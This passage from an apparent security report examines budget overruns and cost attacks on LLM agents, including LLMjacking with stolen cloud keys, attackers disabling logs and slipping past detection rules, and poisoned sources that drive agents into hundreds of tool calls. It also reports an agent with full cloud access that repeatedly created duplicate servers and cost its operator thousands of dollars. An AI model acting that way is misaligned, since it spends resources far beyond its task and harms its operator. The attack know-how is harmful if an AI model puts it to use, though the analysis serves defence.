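The 22 entries about hidden or miscounted costs matter for defence because a cost rule relies on an accurate usage count. Khan simulated sessions with a 2-cent limit and under-reported usage. When the reports showed half of the real cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the limit, with a mean overshoot of 13.9%. When they showed a fifth of the real cost, every session exceeded the limit, with a mean overshoot of 137.9%. In the second case, comparing the count with the true bill after every three calls reduced the number of sessions over the limit to 593 and the mean overshoot to 22.9%. Operators would struggle to do this because real billing data can arrive hours after the calls.

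### Attacks, accidents and the missing rate

None of the 63 overruns is a documented attack. Khan calls them benign and discusses deliberate cost attacks as a related threat. However, the catalogue's labels and categories don't record whether an attacker took part, so some of the overruns could have been attacks. A user who reports an endless loop may not know whether an attacker used a tool to mislead the agent.

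The sample also can't be used to estimate how often budget failures occur, because Khan chose projects partly for showing signs of them, and nobody knows how many runs took place without one. The catalogue leaves out closed products such as Cursor, and someone who lost only 40 cents has little reason to report it. The number of entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but the use of agents also grew.

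Khan found no case in the catalogue where the software stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weak evidence that limits rarely work, because users have nothing to report when a limit stops an overrun early.

A second sample reduces the concern that these failures are specific to the chosen projects. Khan chose 20 agent projects by number of stars, without first looking for budget problems, and read 186 of their 3,461 fault reports. Khan found candidate cases in 12 of the 20 projects. Only one person classified the cases, and for more than half of them the evidence so far is a title and a first comment. The figure also doesn't measure how often runs fail, because a project with a million trouble-free runs and one overrun would count the same as one that fails every day.

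An accidental loop and a malicious tool can leave the same usage record, with many calls, growing input and no finished task. An operator who wants to protect the budget benefits from catching either one. In the previous section's example, a cost rule raised 200 alarms a day, of which 10 were attacks. Suppose 40 of the other 190 were runaway loops that would have cost about as much as an attack. Stopping the run would then be justified for 50 of the 200 alarms, and automatic stopping would save money if interrupting a real customer did up to 41 cents of harm. When only attacks counted, that limit was 6.5 cents.

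The right response to a cost alarm depends on the cause. A loop needs a software fix, and a malicious tool needs to be removed. Locking the user's account helps with neither. A security team may start to ignore the alarms if bugs cause most of them, so it probably makes sense for the engineers who run the application to investigate first. They could refer a case to the security team when the same tool, document or account appears in many expensive sessions.

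The catalogue also contains a false alarm. A multi-agent example in the documentation of Pydantic AI, another agent framework, fails because it exceeds the framework's own default token limit.

### Stolen keys

Deliberate abuse is much better documented when it involves stolen credentials. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an attack that researchers at the security company Sysdig observed. The attackers broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a web framework. They stole cloud credentials from it and used them to try to access Claude models through the owner's cloud account.

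The researchers also found the attackers' script, which could check credentials for ten AI services without asking the models to write anything. In the cloud account, the attackers sent an invalid request and learned from the error message whether the credentials gave access to the model. They also checked whether the account was recording prompts and answers. Brucato found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that passes on requests from many people while hiding the keys it uses, and concluded that the attackers probably meant to sell access.

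The report estimates that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. The calculation uses Claude 2's prices and quotas at the time:

500,000 tokens per minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

This is a worst-case estimate rather than an actual bill. It assumes that an attacker uses the full quota in four regions all day, with equal amounts of input and output.

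Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day, because attackers could now use the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. Sysdig also counted the attackers' requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Attackers usually sent hundreds a day, but they sent 61,000 in three hours on 11 July 2024 and another 15,000 on 24 July. These two bursts made up about nine tenths of the 85,000 requests that Sysdig detected.

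A rule that compares current traffic with normal traffic would easily catch a burst of 61,000 requests, unless the account was very busy. A few hundred requests a day would stand out in an idle account but not in one that serves thousands of customers.

About 95% of the prompts that Sysdig analysed involved role-play, in which a person chats with the model as a fictional character. These attackers wanted to use the model, and the victim's bill was a side effect, so they had a reason to keep the key working and avoid attention. Someone who only wants to run up the bill can spend as fast as the quota allows. The attackers also had no use for prompts designed to raise costs, because a customer who paid for a conversation does not want a puzzle that makes the model reason for 20,000 tokens.

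The researchers traced the abuse through cloud logs. Brucato doesn't say what first drew attention to it, but mentions that the team had switched on the optional logs, which record prompts, answers and token counts. In later attacks, Sysdig saw attackers switch these logs off. Amazon's basic log still recorded each call and the model it used, but not the text. Attackers also began using a new Bedrock interface within 30 days of its release. Its calls appear in the log under a different name, so an alert that matches only the old name would miss them.

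Brucato gives a detection rule that could warn the owner of this kind of theft before the thief has spent anything. It looks for the invalid request that attackers use to test a key, but it detects only that method of testing. An attacker who tests the key with an ordinary one-line question would avoid the rule, though the later bulk use would still show up in the usage record. MSSP Alert quotes the view that such abuse may be obvious only from abnormal logins or spikes in resource use.

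### Bills from 2026

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes two cases. In both, the owner learned of the problem from a credit card charge. The first victim was a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in charges in one day by calling Claude models through Bedrock. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant who specialises in Amazon's cloud, reported this case.

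The agency had been testing a chatbot based on Haiku, a cheap Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock. The attackers that Sysdig observed in 2024 sometimes had to enable a model before they could use it. Amazon dropped that requirement in 2025, before this theft. The $14,000 is less than a third of Brucato's worst-case calculation for one day, but around a thousand times the agency's usual monthly bill.

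In the second case, the operator's own agent ran up the bill, rather than a thief. The operator had given it full access to an Amazon account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing. The agent's plan called for five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus other equipment, and it ran its set-up procedure repeatedly, which created duplicates of everything. A day later, Amazon charged the operator's card $6,531.30, but it later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a server rented for $5 a month could have done the job.

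Lan Tian, a network engineer, documented the episode in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The account also discusses using tarpits, systems that deliberately waste a visitor's time, against the agent. Other people may therefore have added to the cost, although InfoQ's report attributes it mainly to the servers that the agent rented for itself.

A token count would have missed nearly all of this spending, because the money went on servers.

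Several other accounts from 2026 involve keys for Gemini, Google's family of models. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a developer reports that someone abused a key from the client bundle of a prototype that had been idle for five months. A client bundle is the part of a web application that every visitor's browser downloads. The charges reached about $6,000 within 40 minutes. According to Techzine, a developer in Mexico claims that a thief used his start-up's key to run up $82,314 in charges between 11 and 12 February. The start-up normally spent about $180 a month.

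| Case | Cause | Bill | Time | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 operator | Agent rented servers | $6,531 | About a day | $4.50 |
| Three-person agency | Stolen Amazon keys | $14,000 | One day | $9.70 |
| Mexican start-up | Stolen Gemini key | $82,314 | At most two days | At least $28.60 |
| Idle prototype | Exposed Gemini key | About $6,000 | 40 minutes | $150 |

The Gemini figures come from the victims themselves, and at least one of them, the developer of the prototype, was asking Google to review the charges. People are also more likely to publish a large bill than a small one, so the table can't show what a typical theft costs.

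How much an attacker can spend before cost monitoring detects it depends heavily on the delay in billing data. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a member of a family that runs a tyre shop in Brazil reports a $14,000 bill from a key originally meant for Google Maps, and says the billing data took ten hours to appear. At the prototype's rate of $150 a minute, a ten-hour delay would allow $90,000 of spending.

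The prototype is also the only case in the table where the provider is known to have intervened. Google's automated systems suspended the project shortly after the spike. The owner still faced a $6,000 bill, even though the project's normal use was zero, which made the spike about as easy as possible for an automatic rule to detect.

These thefts relied on volume. The most expensive run in the experiments, the meditation task, cost $5.41, so an attacker would need about 2,600 of them to run up the agency's $14,000 bill. Because the thieves bypassed the chatbot, only a limit on the key or the account could have stopped them, and only if it used current data.

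InfoQ recommends watching the cloud provider's activity log instead of its billing data, because the log records new servers and model calls within minutes. This should work well for servers, since few applications rent a large one every hour. An attacker's model calls are harder to spot, because a busy chatbot may make thousands of legitimate calls a day. An alert for them would need a threshold for the number of calls, making it a cost rule with the same false alarms as any other.

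The article also argues that existing controls would have blocked both incidents. That is plausible for the DN42 agent, because Amazon lets customers block an account from renting large servers. The agency could have restricted its key to Haiku, the model the chatbot needed, but a thief could still have used that model. The bill would have grown more slowly but could still have far exceeded $100.

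### How common safeguards are

Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of software for the Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects agents to tools. Only 71, fewer than 2%, had any safeguard against runaway cost visible in the code, and none had all four kinds the scan covered. The researchers checked part of the results by hand.

This is weak evidence of how many agents run without limits. The repositories contain tool servers and the software that carries messages to and from them, while the limits that Zhang and colleagues propose belong in the host. A weather tool can keep its own answers short, but it has no access to the length of the agent's history, the other tools' output or the user's total spending. An agent could therefore have a strict session budget even if none of its tools had safeguards.

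A code scan also can't detect a spending cap that the operator set in a provider's account settings, or a limit in a private gateway between the agent and its tools. It can overstate protection too, because an operator might turn off a limit that appears in the code or set it far too high. A count of repositories gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a server that thousands of agents use.

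More safeguards in tool servers would help when a legitimate tool accidentally returns too much output, or when a planted document reaches the agent through a legitimate search tool. They would not protect against an attacker who runs the server, since the attacker could remove them.

Khan's catalogue gives a better idea of the problems in hosts, although it can't be used to work out a percentage either. Some frameworks had no limit on total spending. Others had one that didn't work as a user would expect, for example because it didn't count the tokens in the prompt or stopped working after an update. One entry describes a token limiter in Mastra that didn't run on each pass through the agent's loop. In six entries, the software silently dropped settings that the user had meant for the provider, so a limit that a user had set in the code could have no effect.

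Maintainers sometimes leave out a limit deliberately. A maintainer of smolagents, another framework, said the team had decided against shortening the agent's earlier steps because doing so "would introduce silent errors". If a limit stops the run instead, developers must decide what to give the user when the work is incomplete. A maintainer of OpenAI's agent software, asked how an agent could end gracefully after reaching its maximum number of turns, said the software did not yet have a good way to do this.

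### What security organisations do about it

OWASP ranked unbounded consumption tenth in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications and sixth in its 2026 list. SC Media links the rise to growing concern about exhausted budgets and to more complex agents. The rise doesn't show that denial-of-wallet attacks have become more common. The category also includes model extraction, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of queries to train a copy of it.

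At least one large security company, Palo Alto Networks, sells an alert for these attacks. Its *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* describes a detector that raises an alarm when a model receives a sudden spike in requests. The detector uses activity logs from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, with a training period of 30 days and a test period of 10 minutes. The alert's severity is "Low", or "Medium" in one variation.

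The low rating seems reasonable because a product launch or a large overnight job can also cause a spike. But a low-severity alert may go unread for a long time, and the idle prototype's $6,000 was spent in 40 minutes.

The alert's description mentions requests, not tokens or dollars. An alert of that kind is suited to detecting stolen keys, and a burst like the 61,000 requests in July 2024 should trigger it in most accounts. It is much less suited to detecting the attacks in the experiments, because a single puzzle that costs 19 cents is one request, and an agent that makes 20 calls for a malicious tool would hardly change the traffic of a busy application. Palo Alto Networks lists the attacker's goal as disrupting or shutting down the service, which also fits a flood of requests better than a few expensive ones.

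Attacks of the second kind have mostly been seen in laboratories. A poisoned source led Forcepoint's research assistant to make 500 tool calls, but the assistant used a simulated lookup instead of a live website. Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen a real example of this scenario, and gave a hypothetical one in which a research agent spends an hour following a long list of fake related articles in a blog post.

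The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The owner of a stolen key knows the bill is wrong, but when a poisoned article somewhat raises the bill for a task the user did ask for, the operator might blame the model, the user or a bug.

Detecting these attacks also requires someone to look for them. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher, told SC Media that security teams rarely watch cloud billing dashboards, while finance departments rarely review prompts or agent design. If a malicious tool added 10% to a company's monthly model bill, the finance department would see the increase but not the tool calls that caused it. The security team could see the tool calls but would have no reason to examine them, because nothing had leaked and every task had finished.
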